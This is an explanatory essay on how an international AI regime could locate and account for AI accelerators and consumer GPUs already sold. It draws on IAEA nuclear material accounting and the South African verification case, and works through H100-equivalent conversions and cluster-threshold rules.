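# Accounting for the AI Accelerators and Consumer GPUs Already in the World

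## The chips already sold and why a regime would have to find them

Under an exclusive regime for artificial intelligence, only a sanctioned project, or a small group of such projects, could legally develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. No such regime exists, but the idea has circulated since at least 2023. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes a version in which states hand the development of advanced AI to a joint international project and outlaw certain forms of it anywhere else.

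A ban like that needs a way to catch people who break it, and most proposals rely on hardware. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, so inspectors who know where the chips are can check what their owners do with them. New chips are fairly simple to track, since a factory can report each one as it leaves the line. Chips already sold are harder, because nobody has a full list of the large stock that companies, universities, governments and smugglers hold.

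### Why the limits fall on chips

Developers build AI models out of data, algorithms and compute. Compute means computing power, which CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes as specialized chips in massive data centers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford, July 2025) argues that states can place checkable controls on compute more easily than on data or algorithms, because compute is a physical asset. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, at 700 watts each, draw 700 kilowatts before cooling, which makes them harder to hide than an algorithm that an engineer can memorize.

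An AI accelerator, such as the H100, Google's TPU or Huawei's Ascend, is a data-center chip built or mainly sold for training and running AI models. A consumer GPU (graphics processing unit) is a gaming or personal-workstation graphics card that can also run AI calculations. Accelerators usually have high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy, while most gaming cards lack it.

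To add up such different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing power of a single H100. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the unit at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Each of those operations is a floating-point operation (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication on numbers with a decimal point. A chip's speed, measured in FLOP per second, is easy to confuse with the total computation in a training run, which is measured in FLOP.

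Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the model performs well. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a question. The same chips can do both, so finding a chip does not show how its owner uses it.

Scher and colleagues would forbid new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. They calculate that, at an optimistic but realistic efficiency, a single H100 would need some 32 years to reach that total, while 10,000 would need a little over a day. The regime therefore applies to clusters, which are sets of chips with links fast enough to share one job. Owners must declare a cluster and accept monitoring if it is large enough to be a "covered cluster", a threshold Scher and colleagues set at 16 H100e. They give the 2025 price of 16 H100s as about $500,000,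 so 10,000 would cost more than $300 million, not including a building to house them. If the trends in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) continue, the leading machine in June 2030 will contain 2 million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and draw as much power as nine nuclear reactors produce.

Few firms can make these chips. Nvidia designs the great majority of accelerators, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms dominate HBM. Scher and colleagues conclude from these bottlenecks that a regime could monitor production without great difficulty, though they note that China's emerging domestic supply chain is an exception.

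### Who proposes to count them

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California. Under their draft agreement of November 2025, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt, possibly for decades, progress toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task). One article requires governments to find existing covered clusters and bring them into declared facilities within 120 days, and a separate article deals with new production. The agreement is strictly a halt, since it allows no project to continue toward superintelligence, but Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project among the conditions that might justify lifting it.

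The second proposal is *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026. It is a recommendation in the form of a scenario, in which decisive action by Washington and Beijing delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Existing companies continue to train models, under a ceiling on capabilities that the two governments raise together. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but speaks only for himself, describes the hardware side in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and move both into licensed data centers that each side's auditors can enter. The plan has no single world regulator. Each country regulates its own companies while the others verify, as Rodriguez and Cox explain in their summary of a podcast about the plan.

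Harack and colleagues examine how states could check many kinds of agreements, which they sort into five families. An exclusive regime would have to combine two of them. States would pool resources in a joint project, which the report rates as verifiable today. The harder part would be regulating everyone else's data centers, which the report rates as unverifiable today and achievable after about five years of serious effort. The report also assumes, as a deliberate worst case, that developers will learn to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, in which case inspectors would have to check small data centers too.

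*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), the other MIRI report, treats locating the chips as a policy goal in its own right. It recommends tracking chips through the supply chain rather than relying on detecting secret data centers, partly because secret sites may be hard to spot and partly because distributed training could let many sites act as one. This would mean finding the chips at some starting point and then monitoring them continuously, for instance with cameras.

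These proposals include a halt, slower AI development coordinated between two rivals, and a set of tools for whatever treaty states might sign. All of them require a count of the chips already sold, because monitoring equipment in one data center gives inspectors no information about another that they don't know exists.

Some people doubt that even a good count would achieve much. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that researchers who can publish freely will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that rules for giant clusters would then not save anyone. Others replied that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that most such progress depends on large amounts of compute. Scher and colleagues share enough of the worry to restrict research as well as chips. The reader's objection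 seems fair against relying on chip controls alone, but it is weaker against counting chips, because a more efficient algorithm would make each missing chip more dangerous.

### Why control of new production is not enough

Production controls apply at particular moments, such as when a chip leaves the plant or crosses a border. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would follow each new accelerator from fabrication through packaging and assembly to its installation in a declared facility. No inspectors followed the chips that went through those steps in 2023. A chip's maker probably knows which server company bought it, but may not know who owns it after a resale or two.

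The maker cannot easily tag a chip after selling it, either. Engineers could write firmware, the low-level software inside a chip, that reports the chip's location. But Scher and colleagues point out that the chips of 2025 lacked such firmware, that owners could decline the update, and that a capable state could probably defeat it. They also think voluntary registration would not be enough. Some owners would refuse, and even if others were willing, Beijing and Washington would each assume the other was holding chips back.

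A regime could perhaps ignore the old stock and wait for new production to reduce it to a small share of the total. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computing trends, finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024. If the world's whole stock grew at that rate and no chip wore out, the chips that existed on the regime's first day would supply 40 percent of all AI computing power after one year, 16 percent after two and about 6 percent after three.

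Scher and colleagues reject this argument because they think the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Ten thousand missing accelerators can do as much arithmetic in the regime's third year as in its first, except for any that fail.

Both sides have a point, and which matters more depends on what the regime is for. In Plan A the sanctioned companies keep adding compute, so a secret project falls further behind each year. As Rodriguez and Cox report it, Plan A holds that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. In that case the existing chips' share of the total is a reasonable thing to watch. Under a halt nobody is supposed to be advancing, so a secret project of fixed size has no open rival to fall behind. New chips might not even swamp the old stock, because MIRI's draft allows the coalition to cap chip production at roughly the level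 needed to replace old chips, with modest expansion. Under such a cap the original stock could remain a large part of the total for years.

Under either plan, the chips already sold matter most at the beginning. On the first day they are all the hardware there is, and their owners can use them at once, whereas a cheat who wants new chips has to get them past inspectors at the factory. Alexander estimates that the better monitoring equipment Plan A relies on is one to two years away. Until it arrives, inspectors must use what Scher and Thiergart call low-tech methods, which means visiting data centers, counting the chips and putting up cameras.

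Scher and colleagues think that large, secret, state-run AI facilities probably did not exist when they wrote, but they warn that this could change as governments grasp what is at stake. A state that expects a treaty can set chips aside while doing so is still legal, and even years of good factory inspections afterwards would not find them.

### Unaccounted stock and hidden compute

The share of existing chips that inspectors could find does not determine what somebody could do with the rest, because "the rest" covers two different quantities.

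The first is the unaccounted stock:

*unaccounted stock = chips estimated to have been made − chips located − chips shown to be destroyed or dead*

Unaccounted-for compute is the gap that remains after all known chips have been counted. It includes mistakes and losses as well as concealment. Hidden compute is the part that someone deliberately conceals and can use.

Suppose suppliers report that they sold a country 1,000 accelerators. Inspectors find 940, and certificates prove that another 30 were destroyed, which leaves an unaccounted stock of 30. A distributor may have recorded an order for ten of them twice. A university may have thrown out a few dead ones without reporting it, and a few more may be sitting in a forgotten storeroom. The rest could be running in a basement, where their owner is hiding them from inspectors. Only the chips in the basement are hidden compute, and an inspector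 cannot tell from the records alone whether there are 30 of them or none.

A suspicious government will be tempted to assume that all unaccounted-for chips have been hidden, while a government that has hidden chips will blame clerical error. MIRI's draft treats broken chips with suspicion, counting each one as working until officials certify its destruction. This rules out the excuse that missing chips simply broke, but it also counts dead chips that honest owners threw away years ago, so the unaccounted-for total overstates the threat.

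The accounting can also miss concealed chips if the production estimate is too low, perhaps because it omits a domestic plant that sells nothing abroad. The number of chips unaccounted for can then come to zero while the concealed ones keep running. Chips may also be moved after inspectors locate them, which is why Scher and Thiergart pair the first count with continued monitoring.

Concealed accelerators do no computing while they are in storage. To use them for a large training job, their owner needs electricity, cooling, network links and people who know how to run one, and investigators can look for each of these as well as for the chips.

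## How plutonium and enriched uranium are accounted for, and what carries over to chips

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar counting problem for more than fifty years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments that have promised not to build nuclear weapons don't divert uranium and plutonium from their civilian plants to make bombs. These checks, called safeguards, use a calculation much like the one for unaccounted chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) argues that, with enough preparation, the main difficulties of checking AI hardware would be ones that nuclear inspectors have already managed.

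Inspectors track plutonium and enriched uranium because acquiring them is the hardest step in making a bomb. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs, and a reprocessing plant extracts it chemically from the spent fuel. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the isotope uranium-235, and an enrichment plant raises that share. Uranium with a share of 20 percent or more is called highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapon-grade uranium is around 90 percent.

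### The material balance

The IAEA sets out its method in a *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). A plant's operator divides the site into areas where staff can measure everything that enters or leaves. They measure the stock in each area, then record every addition, such as a delivery or newly separated plutonium, and every removal, such as a shipment, measured waste or radioactive decay. At the end of the period, often a year, they measure the stock again. The gap between the books and the new measurement is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

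*MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock*

The government sends the accounts to the agency, whose inspectors check them independently. They compare records, count items, weigh containers and analyze samples. They also use seals and cameras to make sure nobody moves material between visits.

Some nuclear material comes in countable items, such as finished fuel assemblies. MUF for these items should be zero, and any other result means that something has gone wrong, perhaps only in the bookkeeping, and must be investigated. In a plant that handles powders and liquids, the agency expects some MUF because instruments are imprecise and some material stays behind in the equipment. MUF can also be negative, which means the plant appears to have gained material.

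To judge whether a gap is dangerous, the agency compares it with a *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU. Both figures allow for material lost in processing.

Inspectors also have to notice a loss in time. Turning plutonium metal into finished bomb parts would take about 7 to 10 days, compared with one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The IAEA based the timeliness goals in its 2001 glossary on estimates like these. Inspectors aimed to detect the loss of a significant quantity within a month for separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium, three months for either material in irradiated fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

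### When ordinary error is larger than a bomb

Consider a plant the size of Rokkasho, in northern Japan. *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* gives its planned throughput as 800 tonnes of uranium in spent fuel a year, and Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002) put the plutonium it could separate at up to 8,000 kilograms. Suppose such a plant begins the year with 500 kilograms, separates 8,000, ships 7,900 and measures 560 at the end. Then:

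*MUF = 500 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 560 = 40 kilograms*

That is five significant quantities, but it may be only measurement error. The agency's expected error for closing a balance at a plutonium reprocessing plant is 1 percent (one standard deviation), a value that dates from the 1970s and that it considers achievable in normal operation. One percent of 8,000 kilograms is 80 kilograms. If the errors follow a bell curve, a plant with no plutonium missing would show a shortfall or surplus of 40 kilograms or more in about six years out of ten.

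Inspectors therefore have to decide how large a gap should raise an alarm. According to the 2001 glossary, the agency usually kept the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent or less, and it counted a 90 percent chance of detection as "high". If the standard deviation is 80 kilograms, the threshold has to be about 130 kilograms of missing plutonium to limit false alarms at an honest plant to one year in twenty. A government would have to remove about 235 kilograms, or 29 significant quantities, to have a 90 percent chance of setting off that alarm.

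The operator can close the balance more often. A monthly balance would cover about 670 kilograms, and if the error stayed at 1 percent, the amount inspectors could detect with 90 percent probability would fall to about 20 kilograms. More frequent balances help most against a single large removal. A government could still take a little each month and keep each discrepancy within the expected error. The agency calls this "diversion into MUF".

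Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded in 1990 that the agency could not meet its own detection goals at large plutonium plants, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*. Greenpeace similarly claimed that tens of kilograms a year could disappear unnoticed at Rokkasho. The Japanese government replied that inspectors also have surveillance and seals, according to CNIC's *Data*, a Japanese citizens' group's commentary on the country's plutonium accounts for 2004. The arithmetic supports Miller's conclusion if inspectors rely on the material balance alone. Cameras and seals can detect removals that measurements would miss, but only on the routes they cover.

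Rokkasho's real accounts for 2007, when the plant was still in trial operation, show a much smaller gap. CNIC gives an opening stock of 737 kilograms, 1,880 kilograms separated, no shipments out and a closing stock of 2,612 kilograms. The closing stock is about 5 kilograms below the sum of the first two figures, a difference attributed in the accounts to waste, radioactive decay and MUF together. At 1 percent, the expected error on 1,880 kilograms would be about 19 kilograms. The result is reassuring but weak evidence that nothing was removed, since a measurement error could have canceled out a removal. CNIC also points out that yearly gaps of less than a significant quantity can add up to more than one over several years.

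Smaller plants are easier to check. The reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe in Germany produced around 300 kilograms of plutonium a year, so a 1 percent error would have been 3 kilograms, well under a significant quantity. Even there, inspectors had trouble measuring solids that did not dissolve, according to PNNL, an American national laboratory.

### Correctness and completeness

A material balance covers only recorded material. Inspectors therefore have to check a government's declaration for both correctness (what it declared is true) and completeness (it declared everything it should have).

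For decades the agency concentrated on checking that countries' declarations were correct. Baker finds that this early system, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and that Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. In 1993 the agency began a program to check that declarations were also complete, and in 1997 it adopted a model for an additional agreement, which requires countries that sign it to report more of their nuclear activities.

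Baker's review of the record finds no known major failure of this stronger system, although such a review would miss a secret plant that nobody has discovered. Hiroshima for Peace, in an assessment written during the COVID-19 pandemic, reports that the agency had concluded for only 72 countries that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For another 60, it was still checking for undeclared material and would confirm only that the declared material was in peaceful use.

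### How inspectors checked South Africa

South Africa secretly built nuclear weapons in the 1980s and then took them apart. By September 1991 it had melted down the highly enriched uranium and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation, the state body that had produced it. It accepted safeguards the same month. According to an account published by PNNL, inspectors then had to establish that none of the uranium was missing. Hundreds of kilograms had been cast into ingots and locked in a safe, but weighing the ingots would not show how much the country had made.

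The team worked forward from production instead. An enrichment plant splits its feed into an enriched product and a depleted remainder, and the uranium-235 that goes in has to come out somewhere:

*uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted remainder + losses*

If South Africa had made more HEU than it declared, the right-hand side would be smaller than the left. IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) records that the two sides did not match at either of the country's two enrichment plants. The team thought the accounting system might be the cause. Staff at the pilot plant, which had made the HEU, measured it carefully, but they had no formal program for measuring the depleted uranium because management gave it little financial value. Depleted uranium was a large part of the balance, so measuring it carelessly could produce a large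 gap.

To test that explanation, the team looked for evidence independent of the uranium accounts. It compared declared production with the plant's electricity use, for which it had figures from 1980 onward, and with logs of which parts of the plant had been running. Safeguards agreements require governments to keep records for only five years, but South Africa had kept many from as far back as the mid-1970s. The corporation would not show the team shipping documents that could identify its foreign suppliers.

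The team returned four more times and examined many thousands of operating records. Technical reports from the pilot plant showed that its output had been reduced by chemical losses specific to its gas mixture and building materials. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), this work substantially reduced the pilot plant's discrepancy, and the team judged it reasonable to conclude that the plant could have made about as much HEU as South Africa had declared. The discrepancy at the other plant, which was designed to make low-enriched uranium, had lower priority and was still unresolved.

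This kind of reconstruction is called nuclear archaeology. At an enrichment plant, investigators compare feed, waste, power use and operating logs. At a reactor, they can look for lasting changes that neutrons caused in its structure, because the number of neutrons limits how much plutonium the reactor could have produced. They can also check one stage of production against the next, such as whether the ash and slag from making uranium metal match the recorded amount of metal.

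The agency never published the size of South Africa's discrepancy, but one can work out how accurate the reconstruction needed to be. *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Albright, 2015) estimates that the pilot plant made about 990 kilograms of HEU with an average enrichment of 68 percent, or roughly 670 kilograms of uranium-235. A significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, less than 4 percent of that total, so an investigation with a larger error could not have ruled out that enough material for a bomb was missing. Albright also reports known losses of about 6 kilograms of HEU in the weapons program and 4 kilograms in making reactor fuel, together containing about 7 kilograms of uranium-235. Inspectors and South African staff later spent years measuring small amounts of HEU in thousands of waste drums, which raised the declared stock slightly.

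In South Africa, the audit of production records provided better evidence than the site visits. In 1992 the team asked to see Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert, where it found a corrugated metal building and no evidence of nuclear testing. A year later it learned that South Africa had dug two shafts there in the 1970s for nuclear tests. The 1992 list of places visited also omits the main weapons plant, which was about 15 kilometers from the enrichment site and contained no HEU by then. The team had found no sign of missing uranium before South Africa admitted that it had built weapons.

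### Whether chips are easier to account for

One large advantage of chips is that they can be counted exactly. A data center that received 10,000 accelerators and sent away 200 should hold 9,800, and weighing errors don't affect that count. In nuclear terms, it is a facility that holds countable items, where material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. Manufacturers also give accelerators serial numbers, which make it harder to count one chip twice or swap it for another. Similarly, the South African team matched identification numbers on leftover weapon parts against the logbooks.

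Chip sales are also often recorded by someone other than the buyer. South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation made the uranium, kept the records and supplied the figures, so inspectors had to check much of its paperwork against other paperwork from the same organization. A company that buys accelerators from Nvidia doesn't control Nvidia's sales records or TSMC's production records, so investigators could check the buyer's figures against them. Where a country makes its own chips, investigators wouldn't have these independent records and would have to estimate output from what went into the factory, much as the inspectors did with uranium feed.

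Running chips also need power and cooling, while 8 kilograms of plutonium metal would fit in a half-liter bottle and can be stored without power. Baker estimates that inspecting AI data centers would cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear safeguards, or less. The estimate assumes that ordinary commercial chips can't be used to get around the rules, but gaming cards may well make that possible.

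One argument against applying nuclear accounting to chips is that chips are harder to find once they are missing from the records. Baker says uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and radioactive. Inspectors in South Africa took environmental samples around suspect buildings because nuclear work can leave traces long after the material has gone. A data center that has shipped out its accelerators has only empty racks. A boxed accelerator emits no radiation and draws no power, and anyone can send it by ordinary freight.

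Private ownership probably makes a bigger difference. In South Africa, one state corporation had produced all the domestic enriched uranium, and the agency still carried out more than 150 inspections in under two years. Chips belong to companies, universities and millions of individuals, most of whom have no reason to keep records for an inspector. South Africa could not account for the natural and depleted uranium in its weapons program because the staff had regarded it as ordinary metal and nobody had recorded it. Owners of five-year-old graphics cards are likely to treat them the same way.

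Most of those owners are also doing nothing wrong. HEU has lawful uses too, but a government under safeguards has to declare it. South Africa, for example, went on to use much of its HEU in a research reactor that makes medical isotopes. Finding a graphics card in a bedroom, by contrast, gives an inspector no evidence of wrongdoing. Nuclear practice offers a partial answer. Governments can ask the agency to exempt small quantities, and the exemption ends if somebody stores the material with safeguarded stock. A chip regime could likewise ignore single cards and count them again once somebody assembles them into a cluster, provided that inspectors learn of the cluster.

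Tricks for fooling nuclear inspectors would also work with chips. The IAEA warns of dummy fuel assemblies and of material borrowed from another plant during an inspection. An owner hiding missing accelerators could fill the slots with dead or cheaper boards, or truck in working ones from another site. Inspecting many sites at almost the same time, as the IAEA did in South Africa in August 1992, makes borrowing harder. Doing this across every large data center in a country would take far more inspectors.

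South Africa was also unusually cooperative. It had already given up its weapons, and it opened every site the team asked to see. A government hiding accelerators would not do that. Harack and colleagues think verification without a state's cooperation is of limited use for computing, because outsiders cannot reliably learn in detail what the state's computers are doing. Satellites and spies may still reveal broad features, such as new power infrastructure.

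Chips seem easier to account for than nuclear material in declared data centers, but not in a first worldwide inventory. Most of the uncertainty at a reprocessing plant comes from instruments, which engineers can improve. For chips already sold, most of it comes from unrecorded resales and unidentified owners, and better instruments don't help with either.

How much this matters depends on how many missing chips would be dangerous, and chips have no agreed significant quantity. The nuclear quantities rest on physics, and the agency's 2001 and 2022 glossaries list the same figures. For chips, the dangerous number also depends on how long they run. Thirty-two H100s would reach Scher and colleagues' training limit in about a year, and 10,000 would reach it in little more than a day. Better algorithms could also lower the dangerous number over time.

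Suppose the world held the equivalent of 10 million H100s. If the smallest loss that mattered were 10,000 chips, inspectors would have to account for 99.9 percent of the stock, which is about as demanding as detecting that 8 kilograms of plutonium are missing from Rokkasho's planned yearly output. If a loss of 32 chips mattered, inspectors could lose track of no more than about three chips in every million.

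## Deciding which chips must be declared

Nuclear inspectors start with an agreed list of materials, but a regime for chips first has to decide what to count, because chips come in hundreds of models and even a games console can run some AI calculations. The regime could name particular models, or set a threshold for each chip's speed, memory or links to other chips. It could also disregard single chips and set a threshold for the total computing power of a cluster.

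### Rules for individual chips

A list of models is the easiest rule to apply, since an inspector can read the model name off the board. But someone has to update the list whenever a new chip comes out, and the same rule applies to a single H100 in a laboratory as to one of 10,000 in a warehouse.

A performance limit needs less updating, but chipmakers can design around it, as Nvidia did with American export controls. The 2022 controls applied to chips that had both high arithmetic speed and fast links to other chips. Nvidia then made the H800 for China, which matched the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower links, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. In October 2023 the United States tightened the limits on arithmetic. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15 percent of the arithmetic power of the H200, a close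 relative of the H100. The H20's memory, however, was unusually fast.

Nvidia can't change chips it has already sold, so designing around the limits is less of a problem for a count of existing stock. But a regime that reused the old export limits would still miss the chips Nvidia designed to fit under them.

A limit on each chip also doesn't account for how many chips a buyer has. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP, examined a proposed chip, the B30A, that would have half the performance of Nvidia's flagship B300 at half the price. A buyer could get the same total performance for the same money by ordering twice as many.

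Scher and colleagues therefore limit the total in a cluster. Inspectors would still need a list of chip models, but they would use it to look up how much each chip adds to the total.

### Converting chips to H100-equivalents

The conversion is a single division:

*H100e per chip = the chip's peak speed ÷ the H100's peak speed*

Both speeds must be for numbers of the same length. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and its predecessor, the A100, peaks at 312 trillion, so one A100 counts as 0.32 H100e. Epoch AI uses 8-bit speeds where a chip supports them, but gets the same result for the A100. Its *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* converts 215,200 A100s into 67,855 H100e.

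For newer chips, the published speed may first need to be converted to a 16-bit figure. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists Nvidia's B200 at 9,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers. Its speed halves each time the numbers double in length, so its 16-bit speed is 2,250 trillion, or 2.3 H100e. Huawei's Ascend 910C performs roughly 800 trillion operations per second, or 0.8 H100e. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card, performs about 210 trillion, or 0.21 H100e.

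| Chip | H100e | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | Bandwidth relative to an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 2.3 | 180 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| H200 | 1.0 | 141 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| H100 | 1.0 | 80 | 3.35 | 1.0 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.8 | 128 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| A100 (80 GB version) | 0.32 | 80 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| RTX 5090 | 0.21 | 32 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 96 | 4.0 | 1.2 |

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read its own memory. Ranking chips by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed moves the H20 from last place to third, ahead of the H100.

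Bandwidth matters most when a chip runs a finished model. To write each word or piece of a word, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and it does little arithmetic with each one. An H100 takes about 21 milliseconds to read a 70-gigabyte model once, and an H20 takes about 17.5, so the H20 is faster for a single user. When a chip serves many users at once, it does more arithmetic per reading, which helps the H100. Training also reuses each parameter many times per reading, so Epoch AI describes its conversions as approximate and most accurate for training.

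The choice of measure can change a national total. ChinaTalk puts China's likely purchases of the H20 at about 1.5 million, which convert to only 224,000 H100e. By bandwidth, they would equal about 1.8 million H100s, eight times as many. The gap between measures also seems to be widening worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports a new index that includes memory and communication between chips. On that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times.

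Even peak arithmetic speed depends on how it is measured. Google's TPU v4 runs at the same speed on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, whereas an H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit ones. A TPU v4 therefore counts as 0.28 H100e by the 16-bit method and 0.14 by the 8-bit method. Nvidia also lists a 16-bit speed for the RTX 5090 that is twice the one used here, for calculations that add up their results less precisely. A treaty would have to specify these details, or owners would choose whichever figure kept them under the limit. Some chips may have no good figure. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* takes its specifications from makers' datasheets and often leaves columns empty. For a chip with no public datasheet, inspectors would probably have to test a sample.

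### The threshold of 16 H100e

Scher and colleagues add a memory test to their threshold of 16 H100e. A set of chips is also a covered cluster if its memory exceeds 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. Two standard eight-chip H100 servers are exactly at the limit, so they are not covered, but a third in the same building would bring all three under monitoring.

The memory test corrects much of the bias in H100e. It takes 107 H20s to exceed the arithmetic limit but only 14 to exceed the memory limit. For the Ascend 910C the numbers are 20 and 11, and for the RTX 5090 they are 76 and 41. Eight B200s exceed both limits.

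It also brings in owners who don't have much computing power. A university department with three old servers, each with eight 80-gigabyte A100s, has only 7.6 H100e. But the servers hold 1,920 gigabytes of memory, so the department would have to declare them.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly to fit their limits on training. Below the ban at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, anyone who wants to train with more than 10<sup>22</sup> needs approval and accepts monitoring. They assume that training runs at half of an H100's peak 8-bit speed, which gives about 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations per second for each H100e. The time a run takes is then:

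*seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of H100e × 10<sup>15</sup>)*

For 100,000 H100e and a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the answer is 10,000 seconds, or a little under three hours.

| Cluster size (H100e) | Time to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Target date for registering clusters of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | about 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | day 1 |
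| 1,000 | about 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | about 4 months | day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | year 2 |
| 1 | about 4 months | 32 years | never |

The target dates come from Scher and colleagues' proposed schedule and closely follow the time each cluster would need to complete a banned run. A run started on 1,000 H100e on the first day would take 12 days, and inspectors should have registered the cluster by day 10. The dates don't match for the very largest clusters, which need only hours, but intelligence agencies probably already know where those are. The schedule conflicts with the draft treaty's own 120-day deadline for all covered clusters. Two years seems more realistic for the smallest clusters.

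For someone training a new model from scratch, two years on 16 H100s is close to a best case. Training with 16-bit numbers would double that time.

The threshold of 16 gives much weaker protection against illegal changes to an old model than against the training of a new one. The draft sets a stricter limit, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, on further training of models that already existed when the agreement began, and sixteen H100s would reach it in about ten weeks. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them.

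### Splitting a stock into small holdings

Suppose a company owns 160 H100s, which together could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about ten weeks. It puts 16 in each of ten rented offices. No office exceeds the limit on speed or memory, and none could finish a banned run alone in less than two years. Bank customers do something similar when they split a large cash deposit into small ones to avoid a reporting rule.

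The company could pass one model from office to office, with each doing a tenth of the training. That would disguise the size of the run, but the work would still take two years. To finish in ten weeks, all ten offices would have to train the same model at the same time and keep exchanging results over the internet, which makes the training somewhat less efficient.

Scher and colleagues answer this by counting connected chips together. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on a job together. The last test has no minimum speed, so the ten offices would become a single covered cluster of 160 H100s as soon as their chips began working on a job together. The draft also forbids owners from breaking up an existing cluster or rotating chips among sites to avoid monitoring.

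The memory limit also makes joint training harder. In its simplest form, every site keeps a complete copy of the model. A common training method stores about 16 bytes for each parameter, so 1,280 gigabytes is enough for roughly 80 billion parameters, with no room left for intermediate results. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters. An owner could get around the limit by storing some of the data in ordinary server memory, but that would slow training.

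A test based on connection works only if inspectors notice the connection. The offices could stay unlinked for a year, then link up and start work on a weekend. A regime could avoid this by also counting chips under common control, meaning all the chips that one person, company or government body owns or directs, wherever they are. The company would then have to declare its 160 chips at once, and investigators could check the total against purchase records without watching network traffic.

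Counting by control would catch some harmless owners. An animation studio with 200 workstations, each containing an RTX 5090, controls 42 H100e that it may never use for AI. A determined cheat could also use shell companies to divide the ownership as well as the chips. The two tests fail in different circumstances, so a regime should probably use both and exempt workstations that people use separately.

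### Lower thresholds and who would bear the burden

A lower threshold would limit how much hardware a cheater could keep at each undeclared site. If it were 8 H100e, which Scher and colleagues mention as a possible revision, the company would need twenty offices instead of ten, and each would have half the memory. But inspectors would have many more places to find. Scher and colleagues consider clusters of 100,000 chips easy to locate and clusters of 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. They chose 16 partly because lower thresholds looked increasingly infeasible.

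They model cluster sizes with a Pareto distribution, which has a few very large clusters and many small ones. If each tenfold cut in the threshold multiplied the number of clusters by five, then for every cluster above 10,000 H100e there would be 5 above 1,000, 25 above 100 and about 90 above 16. Each tenfold cut would add only half as much computing power as the one before, because it would add five times as many clusters, each a tenth of the size. Inspectors would therefore have to check many more clusters to find less additional computing power.

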